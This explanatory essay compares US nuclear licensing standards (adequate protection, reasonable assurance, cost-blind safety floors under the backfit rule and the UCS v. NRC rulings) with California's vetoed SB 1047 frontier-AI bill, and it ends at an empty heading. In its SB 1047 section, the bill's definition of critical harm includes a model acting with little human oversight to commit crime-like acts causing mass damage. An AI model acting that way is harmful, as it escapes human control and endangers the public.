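# Adequate Protection, Reasonable Assurance and Reasonable Care: Nuclear Safety Standards and AI Legislation

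## What a legal safety standard has to settle

Under US nuclear safety law, a nuclear power plant may not run until a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant will give the public "adequate protection". In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, an artificial intelligence bill that for a time also used "reasonable assurance" to describe what AI companies would have to show about their largest models. The version that passed used "reasonable care" instead, the ordinary standard of negligence law. No known drafting document traces the earlier wording to nuclear law, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

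Adequate protection is the level of safety a nuclear plant must reach, and reasonable assurance is how confident the regulator must be that the plant reaches it. The two phrases are easy to run together because Congress has done so itself. The U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review* section contains the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and a provision of the Code on temporary operating licenses requires "reasonable assurance" that operation "will provide adequate protection".

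A law might allow a dam a one in ten thousand chance of failure each year. An inspector could be 60 percent or 99 percent confident that a particular dam meets that limit. The legislature can make either the limit or the required level of confidence stricter without changing the other.

### Five questions

A safety standard has to settle at least five questions, including how safe something must be and how much confidence in its safety is required. When a statute leaves one of them open, an agency, a company or a judge ends up settling it.

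1. How much risk does the law allow? No power plant is free of risk and no AI model is either, so there is a line somewhere. Lawmakers can draw it with a number. More often they use a word such as "adequate" or "unreasonable", and somebody has to give the word its content later.
2. How much confidence must the decision-maker have? Certainty is not on offer for a machine that has never run. The choice lies somewhere between a decent guess and near-proof.
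3. Does cost count? Suppose a safety measure would prevent a few deaths and cost a billion dollars. If the law weighs risk against expense, the measure may fail the test. If the law sets a safety floor, a minimum level that a plant must meet whatever it costs, the price is no excuse. Adequate protection is a floor of this kind: under the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court ruling, the NRC may not consider cost in setting or enforcing it.
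4. Who decides? It can be a public official, the company itself, an auditor, or a judge and jury.
5. When? The decision can come before the plant or model operates, or after it has hurt someone. There are really two dates to watch, the date on which a duty begins and the date on which somebody can enforce it, and they can lie far apart.

Stern adjectives are a poor guide to how strict a standard is, because a strict answer to one question can lose most of its force if the answer to another is loose. A law could forbid all but the tiniest risk and then let the company judge whether it had complied. A vaguely worded law could still be strict if the company had to satisfy an expert agency before switching anything on.

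### How a US nuclear plant gets its license

Congress set the basic rule in Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now the *License applications* section of the U.S. Code. It requires an applicant to supply whatever technical information the regulator needs to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Applicants for commercial reactors must supply this information under oath or affirmation.

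The first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Members of Congress worried about that double role as early as 1957. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission and created the NRC only to regulate. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), published in the Federal Register, recounts this history. Five commissioners head the NRC, which oversees 94 operating commercial reactors.

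Most of those reactors went through a two-step process in which the company applied for a construction permit, built the plant, and then applied for a license to operate it. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Act as establishing this sequence. It also held that the agency must make a positive finding of safety before it licenses a reactor to operate, so a construction permit does not guarantee an operating license.

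The company's application consists mainly of a long Safety Analysis Report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, this report contains the plant's design, detailed data about the site, and a set of hypothetical accidents, along with the plant features that would prevent them or reduce their effects. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then examine the site's earthquake record and surrounding population, the plant's design, its response to the hypothetical accidents, its expected discharges, the emergency plans, and whether the applicant is technically competent to run the plant. The staff write their own report of their conclusions. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the commissioners a second opinion, and there is a separate environmental review.

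The last step is the finding. *Issuance of operating license*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), lists what the NRC has to find. The plant must be substantially complete and built in line with its permit. The applicant must be qualified. There must also be "reasonable assurance" that the applicant can run the plant "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and will follow the rules. If the NRC can't make these findings, it can't issue the license, and the plant can't operate.

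Since 1989 companies have had another route, a combined license that covers both building and operating. The applicant specifies in advance the inspections and tests it will carry out and the results that will count as passing. The NRC lets the plant start only after verifying that the plant has passed. On either route, the NRC oversees the plant throughout its life and can order changes, called backfits, even after approving it.

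Much of this procedure is now changing. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, according to an NRC rule of October 2026. That rule lets applicants rely on earlier Energy Department or military authorizations of the same reactor design. In July the NRC (2026) had proposed a much broader rewrite, covering nearly every stage from design approval to decommissioning. The hearing that the Act requires before construction used to check the staff's finished review. Under the policy statement in the Federal Register, it is now a public meeting about 30 days after the NRC accepts a complete application. Members of the public can still request a separate hearing to contest specific issues, and the agency now aims to finish most of those in about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed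 Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the advisory committee's reviews will concentrate on novel designs and safety-significant issues.

None of these measures removes the safety finding. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the rule on contested hearings leaves the standards for a license unchanged. The measures change how many people review an application, and for how long, before the NRC makes that finding. The agency says a formal second check on its staff was "simply unnecessary". That may be right, but it is a claim about confidence in the finding rather than about how safe a plant has to be.

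### Frontier models and SB 1047

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it. Unlike a reactor, a model doesn't have to stay where it was built. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish them. Once it publishes them, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer can't recall them.

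SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote in February 2024, aimed to prevent the worst harms that frontier AI models might cause. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to a "covered model", which in the main case meant one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. (A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would need about twelve days to do that many.) The bill defined "critical harm" as any of the following: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of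 comparable gravity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that the Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The legislature passed the final version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, two days after Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) had urged him to judge it on its actual text. The bill therefore never took effect, and no court had to interpret it.

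Unlike the nuclear procedure, the final text did not require a license. The law can hold people responsible without one. A seller doesn't need the state's permission to sell a ladder, for example, but is still liable for a rotten rung. A legislature can set out people's duties, require them to keep records, and give an official the power to sue those who don't comply.

SB 1047 followed this pattern but required much more documentation. Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, which is a plan for testing the model and limiting its risks. The developer would have had to publish that plan, with redactions where necessary, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record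 the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It would have had 72 hours to report any incident that raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, but the developer made that judgment, and no official had to agree before release.

The Assembly committee stressed in its analysis that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". This seems plainly correct for the final text. The June version before the committee was closer to a licensing regime than that statement suggests, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before putting a model to use. The certificate would not have been a government license, but it would have let someone other than the developer block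 a model's use. The final text kept a yearly audit but dropped the requirement for a certificate before use.

### A regulator's finding, a company's signature, a court's judgment

The NRC, an outside agency, makes its finding before a plant operates, and the plant can't run without it. The company does most of the analysis, as it would in any system. When the NRC certifies a reactor design, for example, it bases its safety review mainly on what the applicant submits. Licensing adds the requirement that this analysis persuade someone with no stake in the project.

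Under self-certification, a company examines its own conduct, signs a statement that it has met the standard, and can proceed without an outside reviewer's approval. SB 1047 would have required such a statement every year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's own protocol might not be enough to prevent them, and explain how the signing officer had checked. For a new model, it was due within 30 days after release, so the state could have received it after the model had already been in public use for a month.

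There is some reason to trust developers this far. They currently know their models better than any agency does, and Brookings counts it in the bill's favor that they could design the details of their own protocols and so change methods as the technology changes. But the person signing works for the company that wants to sell the model. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with that letter. The yearly outside audit was meant to help with this problem. However, the developer picked and hired the auditor, who could report that the developer had broken the bill's rules but had no power to hold a model back.

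A court usually acts last, on a single case in which the harm is already known. In a negligence suit, it considers whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would have in the same situation. This is a judgment about the defendant's conduct rather than the product's safety, so a careful developer can owe nothing even if its model does terrible damage. If a careless developer happens to cause no harm for years, there is no case to bring during that time. Courts also hear nuclear cases, but in 1961 and 1987 the judges were reviewing the agency's reading of its own statute rather than deciding for themselves whether a reactor was safe.

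When a court could have intervened under SB 1047 is not quite settled. Brookings reads the final version as allowing the Attorney General to sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The California bill's text requires actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety for the large civil penalties, but it lists court orders to stop a violation as a separate remedy without that condition. Under either reading, if a developer had ignored its own protocol for a year, the Attorney General could not have collected those penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent.

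## A safety floor set without regard to cost

The Atomic Energy Act has two provisions on how safe a nuclear plant must be, but only section 182(a), the source of the adequate-protection requirement, obliges the NRC to act. The other, section 161, authorizes the agency to set any standards it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health "or to minimize danger to life or property", and to regulate the design, location and operation of plants for the same purposes.

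Neither passage mentions cost. That omission led to a lawsuit in the 1980s over whether the NRC may reject a safety improvement because it is too expensive. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for improvements that go beyond adequate protection. The NRC's documents often use "no undue risk" in place of "adequate protection", and the court found that the agency treats the two phrases as interchangeable.

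### The 1985 backfit rule

The dispute concerned plants that were already licensed. Reactors run for decades, and engineers keep finding ways to make them safer, so the regulator has to keep deciding which improvements to require at older plants. These required changes, called backfits, range from new equipment to new operating procedures. The regulator's first backfit rule, from 1970, let it order changes that would provide "substantial, additional protection" required for public health and safety.

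The rule had critics on both sides. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, complained that the rule had not made the agency consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the chairman of the NRC's own Regulatory Reform Task Force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases might have made plants less safe. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that people disagreed even about what counted as a backfit. It called for a precise definition and for a designated NRC official to impose each new requirement on the basis of a documented analysis. The two sides' complaints are compatible, because an agency with no settled method can easily order some pointless changes and miss some necessary ones.

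The NRC's new rule, which took effect in October 1985, added a cost test. The agency would order a backfit only if the change would substantially increase safety and the added safety justified the cost. Before ordering one, the NRC had to write an analysis of nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, and the burden on the agency's own resources.

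The cost test did not apply when a plant needed a change to comply with its license or with NRC rules, or when the NRC had to act at once to prevent undue risk. A footnote covered changes that were necessary to prevent undue risk but were not urgent. The NRC still had to analyze those changes, but it could consider cost only when choosing among solutions that would each prevent the risk.

The rule appears to set a safety floor with a cost test above it, but the explanation that the NRC published with the rule allowed cost to influence the floor itself. The agency wrote that it did not intend the exceptions to cover "new or modified interpretations" of what counts as no undue risk, so the cost test would apply to those. Its lawyers confirmed in their brief to the court that cost was irrelevant to whether a plant had to meet the "no undue risk" standard, but that the NRC would do a cost-benefit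 analysis before setting any new version of that standard.

Suppose a new earthquake study shows that plants built to the accepted standard are more dangerous than anyone had thought. On the NRC's reading of its rule, it could enforce the old standard at any price but raise it only if the benefits justified the cost to owners. The agency would therefore have had to weigh cost before requiring more protection against any danger it learned of after 1985.

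### What the court decided in 1987

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, challenged the rule, arguing that the Act bars the NRC from considering cost when it orders a backfit, whatever the backfit's purpose. The court rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. The judges said they did not have to defer to the agency because the case raised a pure question of what the statute means. They added that the answer was clear enough that deferring would not have changed the result.

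The court began with the words of section 182(a), which concern only health and safety. When Congress wanted cost-benefit analysis, it had asked for it explicitly, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, ten years before the first Atomic Energy Act. Courts had also read parts of the Clean Air Act as excluding cost where the text did not mention it. But Judge Mikva, who wrote for the court, conceded that the wording did not settle the matter. "Adequate" implies some discretion, and a reasonable reader might think it extends beyond safety.

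The court also relied on the history of the Act. In 1946 Congress made the production of nuclear material a government monopoly because of the danger. In 1954 it let private companies in, while a Senate report warned that the technology posed "grave threats to the very existence of civilization". Congress regulated the new industry strictly, and the court found nothing in the 1954 amendments or their legislative history to suggest that the regulator could consider cost.

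The court also quoted hearings from 1974, when Congress was creating the NRC. An officer of the industry's trade association asked for proof that safety changes were worth the delay and expense. Representative Holifield replied that this would "undoubtedly involve some changes in the Atomic Energy Act". When Senator Ribicoff asked whether cost ever prevented the use of the newest safety devices, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of regulation answered, "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money." These remarks are weak evidence of what Congress meant twenty years earlier, but better evidence that the regulator and at least some of its overseers already understood the law this way.

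The court cited as precedent *Power Reactor*, a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court had assumed that the regulator could not consider money already spent on building a plant when deciding whether the plant could run. The judges admitted that this was narrower than the rule they were adopting. A decision by the agency itself gave their rule stronger support.

In *Maine Yankee Atomic Power Co.* (1973), several parties to a licensing case urged the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh risks against benefits in deciding whether a plant gave adequate protection. The commission refused. It agreed that it had to assess the nature and extent of the risks, but said that a plant's usefulness does not affect how well the public is protected: "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". The commission said it might have set aside the wording of the Act if the legislative history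 had shown that Congress expected such balancing, but it found no such history.

*Maine Yankee* was mainly about the benefits of having a plant, while the backfit case was about the cost of making one safer. The same principle covers both because neither the demand for electricity nor the price of a pump changes the probability of a meltdown or the number of people it would hurt. The NRC's general counsel had also read *Maine Yankee* broadly. In a 1979 memorandum, he argued that *Power Reactor* left open whether cost could ever be considered, but advised the commissioners that they would have to overturn *Maine Yankee* before they could balance adequate protection against economic cost or the need for power.

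The D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection consists of, meaning which safety measures every plant must have. It also may not consider cost when applying that decision to a particular plant, which it must do "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Excluding cost from only one of these stages would not achieve much. If the NRC could consider cost when setting the level of protection, it could choose a low level because a higher one was expensive, and then strictly enforce the low one. People living near a struggling utility's plant would get less protection than those near a rich utility's plant if cost could influence enforcement.

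The court said that adequate protection "almost certainly will not" mean zero risk. Borrowing a comparison from a 1980 Supreme Court case about workplace chemicals, it noted that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some danger. If some risk is acceptable, the regulator has to stop adding safety measures somewhere, but it may not use the most obvious reason for stopping, which is that the next measure costs too much for the safety it adds.

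On the court's reading of the Act, the NRC must ignore cost when it sets the floor of adequate protection, but may let cost decide whether it requires anything more. The court reasoned that section 161 must let the agency go beyond adequate protection, because section 182(a) already obliges it to secure that much and section 161 would otherwise add nothing. Since the NRC doesn't have to use this extra power at all, it may choose to use it only where the benefits seem worth the money, "even to the extent of conducting strict cost-benefit analyses".

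The judges conceded that they could have read the 1985 rule in a way that fit this structure, but they chose not to because the agency's own statements suggested a different reading. They called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and wrote that they suspected the NRC had made it vague on purpose. They vacated the entire rule and the staff manual chapter that implemented it.

### Judge Williams's objection

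Judge Williams agreed with the result and with the optional tier, but he did not join the part of the opinion on section 182(a). He called that part dictum, meaning remarks that are unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. In his view nobody had raised the question, since the NRC had defended its cost test entirely under section 161 and had not claimed that section 182(a) let it consider cost. He would have sent the rule back only because the agency's explanations appeared inconsistent.

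That complaint is open to dispute. The NRC did disclaim section 182(a), but its brief also described a cost test for changing the meaning of "no undue risk", the agency's usual name for the section 182(a) standard. It's hard to see how the court could have ruled on that test without saying whether the section allowed it.

Williams also worried about substance. He imagined a very expensive safety measure that would save a modest number of lives, in a country so short of energy that losing its nuclear plants would bring economic shocks worse than those of the 1970s. More people might die from the shortage than the measure would save. In his view, a regulator that had to ignore this would be treating the Act as a "suicide pact". He thought the scenario remote and noted that Congress could always amend the law, but he saw no reason for the court to commit itself in advance.

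The majority had no direct answer to this. *Maine Yankee* makes the problem worse, if anything, because under that decision the need for a plant's electricity has no bearing on whether the plant is safe enough. The deaths in Williams's example are not economic costs in the ordinary sense, but it is still not clear that the regulator could count them. "Adequate" is loose enough that the regulator might avoid the problem by deciding that a lower level of protection was adequate, but it could not give its actual reason for choosing that level.

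Williams also made the best practical case for an optional tier. Some safety features are cheap to include in a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, he argued, it would have to require such a feature either in every plant, which might force some old ones to close, or in none, which would deny the neighbors of new plants a safety gain well worth its price. He did not expect owners to add these features voluntarily, because bankruptcy and statutory limits on liability mean that an owner might not pay the full cost of an accident and so has less reason to prevent one.

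### The rule since 1988

In June 1988 the NRC issued a revised rule that kept the cost test and most of the old structure but removed the ambiguity. The cost test no longer applied when the agency was "defining or redefining" what level of protection is adequate, a situation in which the 1985 version had allowed the NRC to consider cost. A new paragraph also required the NRC to order any backfit a plant needs for adequate protection.

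UCS sued again. Its main argument was that the NRC could still consider cost without anyone noticing, because the rule didn't distinguish improvements necessary for adequate protection from those that go beyond it. If the agency found a measure too expensive, it could classify the measure as going beyond adequate protection and then reject it under the cost test. UCS wanted the court to require "objective criteria" for making the distinction. It also argued that the cost-benefit method was arbitrary and biased toward cost, and that the rule violated the public's right to participate.

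The D.C. Circuit upheld the revised rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), with Judge Mikva again writing the opinion. The court rejected a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written rather than how an agency has used it. According to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), a summary in a reporter of environmental cases, the court found that the NRC had responded to the weaknesses of the 1985 rule by clearing up its ambiguities. UCS could still sue over particular uses of the rule. The court also treated the 1987 reading of the Act as settled and binding law, so Williams's view that part of it was dictum did not prevail there.

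UCS had identified a real weakness, though, because a ban on considering cost is hard to enforce when the agency decides which changes the ban covers. A judge can check whether the NRC gave cost as a reason, but it's much harder to show that cost was the real reason the NRC called a plant adequate as it stood.

The 1988 wording is still in force with modest amendments, the latest from 2024. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the NRC may skip the cost test in three situations:

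- The plant needs the change to comply with its license, with NRC rules or orders, or with its owner's written commitments.
- The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate.

The agency has to document why one of these exceptions applies, although in an emergency it can act first and write up its reasons later.

The compliance exception covers more than the floor does. The NRC might adopt a requirement that goes beyond adequate protection after deciding that it is worth the money. Cost largely stops mattering once that requirement is in the rules. A plant that falls short of it can't demand a new cost-benefit analysis before the NRC orders the repair. Under NRC guidance written after the 1989 ruling, the agency will not consider economic costs when ensuring compliance.

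Cost can also play a limited role at the floor itself, in the choice among methods that would each reach adequate protection. This keeps the sensible part of the 1985 footnote. The owner can ordinarily choose the method it prefers, and will presumably consider the price. When the NRC has to prescribe a particular method, it may consider cost too, provided that the method fully achieves adequate protection.

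The backfit rule may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations. Hale's summary, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), lists among the changes an update to how the agency sets new or revised requirements for existing plants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) expects the final version on March 31, 2027. In February the agency was still aiming for November 2026, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). The NRC has considerable freedom to rewrite the cost test for optional improvements, but much less to change the rule for the safety floor, because the court based the ban on considering cost on the Act itself, which the agency can't amend by regulation.

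### One upgrade, worked through both tiers

The NRC has to put a dollar value on the radiation exposure a safety improvement would prevent in order to compare its benefit with its cost. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the likely biological harm to a person. A person-rem is a unit of total dose across a population. If 1,000 people receive one rem each, or 10,000 people receive a tenth of a rem each, the total is 1,000 person-rem.

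In 1995 the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000, double its earlier figure. It multiplied the value of a statistical life, which it put at $3 million, by the chance that one person-rem causes a serious health effect such as cancer, which it put at 0.00073. The value of a statistical life is roughly what a large group of people would together pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. The product is $2,190, which the agency rounded to the nearest thousand. The NRC (2022) has since updated the factor and adopted a method for keeping it current, but still calculates it by the same kind of multiplication. The example below uses the 1995 value and then a much higher one.

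Suppose a nuclear plant has 25 years left to run, and its owner could install an extra cooling pump for $30 million. The pump would reduce the annual chance of one type of severe accident from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. The accident would give the surrounding population a total dose of one million person-rem.

The pump lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 4 in 100,000. Over 25 years that comes to about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying by one million person-rem gives an expected saving of 1,000 person-rem, which is worth $2 million at $2,000 each. (This leaves out contaminated land and the loss of the plant, and it doesn't discount benefits that arrive in later years.)

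Suppose first that the NRC considers the plant adequately protected without the pump. The pump is then an optional improvement, which the agency can require only if the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost. An 80 percent cut in the chance of a severe accident might well count as substantial. But on these figures the owner would spend $30 million for a benefit of $2 million, so the NRC could not order the pump. Even at $15 million per statistical life, five times the 1995 figure, and with the same cancer risk, a person-rem would be worth about $11,000 and the whole benefit about $11 million, still less than the cost.

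The answer could be different for a reactor that is still being designed. If the designers could include the same pump for $1.5 million, with the same benefit, it would pass even at the 1995 value. This is Williams's example of a safety feature that makes sense in new plants but not in old ones, and section 161 lets the NRC treat the two differently.

Now suppose the NRC finds that the plant does not provide adequate protection without the pump or something equally good. The agency no longer weighs cost against benefit. It must order a fix even though the fix costs fifteen times its estimated benefit, and a lack of money doesn't entitle the owner to keep running the plant without adequate protection. If a $12 million change to the existing cooling system would also provide adequate protection, the owner can ordinarily choose that instead, but it can't choose a $2 million change that provides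 only most of the required protection.

The last possibility is that the plant meets the accepted standard, but new evidence convinces the NRC that the standard was too low. Under the 1985 rule, as the agency's lawyers described it, a higher standard had to pass a cost-benefit analysis, and this one would have failed if other plants had figures like these. Since 1988 the NRC has had to decide what is adequate without considering the $30 million cost, and then order the fix at every plant that falls short.

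At the existing plant, the pump, its price and the accident are the same in each case. The outcome depends on whether the NRC judges that the plant provides adequate protection without the pump, and neither the Act nor the backfit rule sets a numerical threshold for that judgment.

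## How the NRC decides what is adequate

Congress did not define "adequate". The D.C. Circuit told the NRC what it may not consider in setting the level of protection, but not what that level should be, so the agency decides it. The NRC usually presumes that a plant that follows NRC regulations gives the public adequate protection. Where the regulations don't fit the problem, the agency uses its own judgment, and it can raise the level when it learns that the old one was too low.

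### Compliance as the working test

The NRC presumes that an applicant that complies with its regulations on a particular issue has shown reasonable assurance of adequate protection on that issue, unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption goes back to *Maine Yankee*, the 1973 decision that also excluded a plant's usefulness from the safety judgment. Travers (1999), then head of the NRC staff, restated it for the commissioners in *Proposed Guidelines for Applying Risk-Informed Decisionmaking in License Amendment Reviews*.

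The NRC applies the Act's vague standard of "adequate protection" through regulations, license conditions and orders. Inspectors can't measure adequacy, so they check things like whether a backup generator starts in time and whether the welds match the approved drawings. Most of the content of "adequate protection" is therefore in these specific requirements rather than in the Act.

The regulations are an imperfect guide to what counts as adequate protection, though. Some require more than that, and the text of a rule rarely shows which ones do, so breaking a rule doesn't prove that a plant's protection is inadequate. Following every rule doesn't quite prove that it is adequate either, because the people who wrote them could only address dangers they had thought of.

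The NRC fills those gaps with case-by-case judgment. When it rewrote the backfit rule in 1988, it declined to define adequate protection and said it would use the engineering and scientific evidence before it to decide what the standard required. The D.C. Circuit accepted this approach in its 1989 ruling.

### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC has come closest to a numerical standard in its August 1986 policy statement on safety goals. Under its two general goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of generating electricity by competing methods.

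Two numerical objectives go with them. The first concerns the risk of dying soon after an accident from a very high dose of radiation. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, that risk should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of sudden death from all other accidents, such as car crashes and falls. The second is that, for people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. In the 1980s an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, and of dying of cancer about 2 in 1,000. The objectives therefore come to roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year.

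Checking a plant against these figures means modeling weather, evacuation and doses for miles around, so the NRC usually uses two simpler benchmarks. The first is that damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If all 94 operating reactors exactly met that benchmark, the country could expect about one such accident a century. The second is that a large early release, in which a great deal of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. Meeting this benchmark roughly ensures that the plant meets the first health objective. If the average neighbor has a 5 percent chance of dying promptly in such a release, the yearly risk of such a death is below 5 percent of 1 in 100,000, or 5 in 10 million.

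The NRC does not treat any of these numbers as the definition of adequate protection. In 1986 it considered that its existing regulations already ensured adequate protection. It intended the goals as a target for improving the regulations as a whole, so a plant could miss a goal and still provide adequate protection under the law.

The agency also had reason to distrust the estimates. Engineers produce them by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways an accident could start, work out what else would have to fail for the core to melt, and combine the probabilities. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, recounts how the first big American study of this kind, in 1975, used uncertain data on equipment and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and aging parts. The NRC backed away from the study in 1979. The accident at Three Mile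 Island later that year made the method look more useful, because the study had ranked that type of accident among the most probable. But it also made the method's overall estimates look less trustworthy, because operators who lacked the information and training to understand what was happening had made the accident worse, and the study had not properly allowed for that.

Travers gave a further reason in 1999, writing that a total risk figure leaves out much of what goes into a judgment of adequacy, including the quality of construction and maintenance. He had more confidence in estimates of how much a particular change would add to the risk, because mistakes in the parts of the model that the change doesn't affect matter less. He also noted that the NRC's limits for such increases came largely from its guidelines for backfit analysis. Those guidelines belong to the tier of regulation in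 which the NRC considers cost, so they are an awkward basis for defining adequate protection, which must be decided without regard to cost.

Distrust of total risk estimates was well founded in 1979. How far it should extend is less clear now that the NRC relies on risk estimates for so much else, but the distinction between total risk and a change in risk still holds.

### When risk estimates can override compliance

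Travers wrote his paper because of a proposed repair at the Callaway plant in Missouri. The owner wanted to fix steam generator tubes, the thin pipes that separate a reactor's radioactive water from the water it boils, with sleeves made of a new material. The request met the existing requirements, but those were written without such a material in mind. If meeting the requirements had been enough, the staff would have had to approve the repair without asking how it affected the risk of an accident.

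He answered that compliance with the rules is only presumed to be adequate, and that the staff can rebut this presumption in "special circumstances". These arise when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, or shows that a known one is much more likely than people had thought. The burden of proof then shifts from the company, which normally has to show that it meets the rules, to the staff, who have to show that meeting them is not enough.

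Under the process he proposed, staff first screen for requests that involve new materials or methods, or that could otherwise create a risk the rules didn't anticipate. For those, they ask whether the change would leave enough safety margin and enough independent layers of protection, and whether it would raise the risk by more than the agency's guidelines allow. The guidelines generally allow an increase in core damage frequency of up to 1 in 100,000 per year, provided the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. For large early releases, both figures are ten times lower.

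Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 per year, and a new type of repair would add 2 in 100,000. The repair complies with every rule, and the new total of 5 in 100,000 is within the benchmark. But the increase is twice what the guidelines allow, so the staff would ask the company for more information about the risk. The company can refuse to supply a risk analysis, but the staff won't issue the license amendment until they have assessed the risk themselves, and a refusal may be grounds for rejecting the request. If the staff conclude that the plant would no longer give adequate protection, they must reject the request. If the company adds a compensating safeguard, or the engineering looks sound for other reasons, the staff can approve it.

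Crossing the limit starts an inquiry but does not decide its outcome. Travers said the guidelines "are not intended to define adequate protection". He expected such inquiries to be rare. In a sample of about 700 submissions from plant owners, only about 10 percent might have affected a plant's overall risk model, and he thought just a few of those would change the risk substantially. The NRC adopted the approach as guidance in 2001.

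### Moving the floor after Fukushima

Rebutting the presumption deals with one plant at a time, but after the Fukushima accident the NRC changed what it regarded as adequate for the whole industry. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders to American plants, which did not all have the same legal basis.

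| Order | What it required | Legal basis in 2012 | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation strategies | Equipment and plans to keep fuel cool and containment intact after an extreme natural event that hits every reactor on a site | Necessary for adequate protection | Part of the 2019 rule |
| Hardened vents | Reliable vents to relieve pressure at boiling-water reactors with two older containment designs | Necessary for adequate protection | Outside the 2019 rule; a 2013 order replaced it |
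| Spent fuel pool instruments | Reliable gauges of the water level in the pools that hold used fuel | A special exemption from the backfit rule | Part of the 2019 rule |

The NRC issued the first two orders because it had concluded from Fukushima that adequate protection required more than it had previously asked for. It had not caught the plants breaking its rules, and it did not have to show that the equipment was worth its price. Owners had until as late as the end of 2016 to comply, and the plants kept running in the meantime because the agency saw no imminent danger. The NRC can therefore find a measure necessary for adequate protection and still let plants run before it is in place.

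The commissioners treated the order on gauges differently. They considered the gauges a significant improvement, but did not find them necessary for adequate protection or apply the cost test. They exempted the order from their own backfit rule, which has no category for such a requirement.

The NRC's staff had drafted a rule to make the emergency strategies and the pool gauges permanent requirements. The draft also required plants to prepare for the flood and earthquake hazards that owners had recalculated since 2012, some of which were worse than the plants had been built for. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove the requirement to prepare for the recalculated hazards. The final rule, the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), made the two orders generally applicable. The majority left the new hazard estimates to plant-by-plant reviews, in which the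 agency would have to justify any further demand under the backfit rule. Commissioner Jeff Baran dissented, objecting that plants would have to be ready only for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier.

Both sides agreed that plants needed a strategy for extreme natural events. They disagreed about whether every plant's strategy had to handle the flood that engineers expected in the 1970s or the one they expect now. Neither the Act nor the 1986 goals specify which flood to use.

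### What the reforms of 2024 to 2026 change

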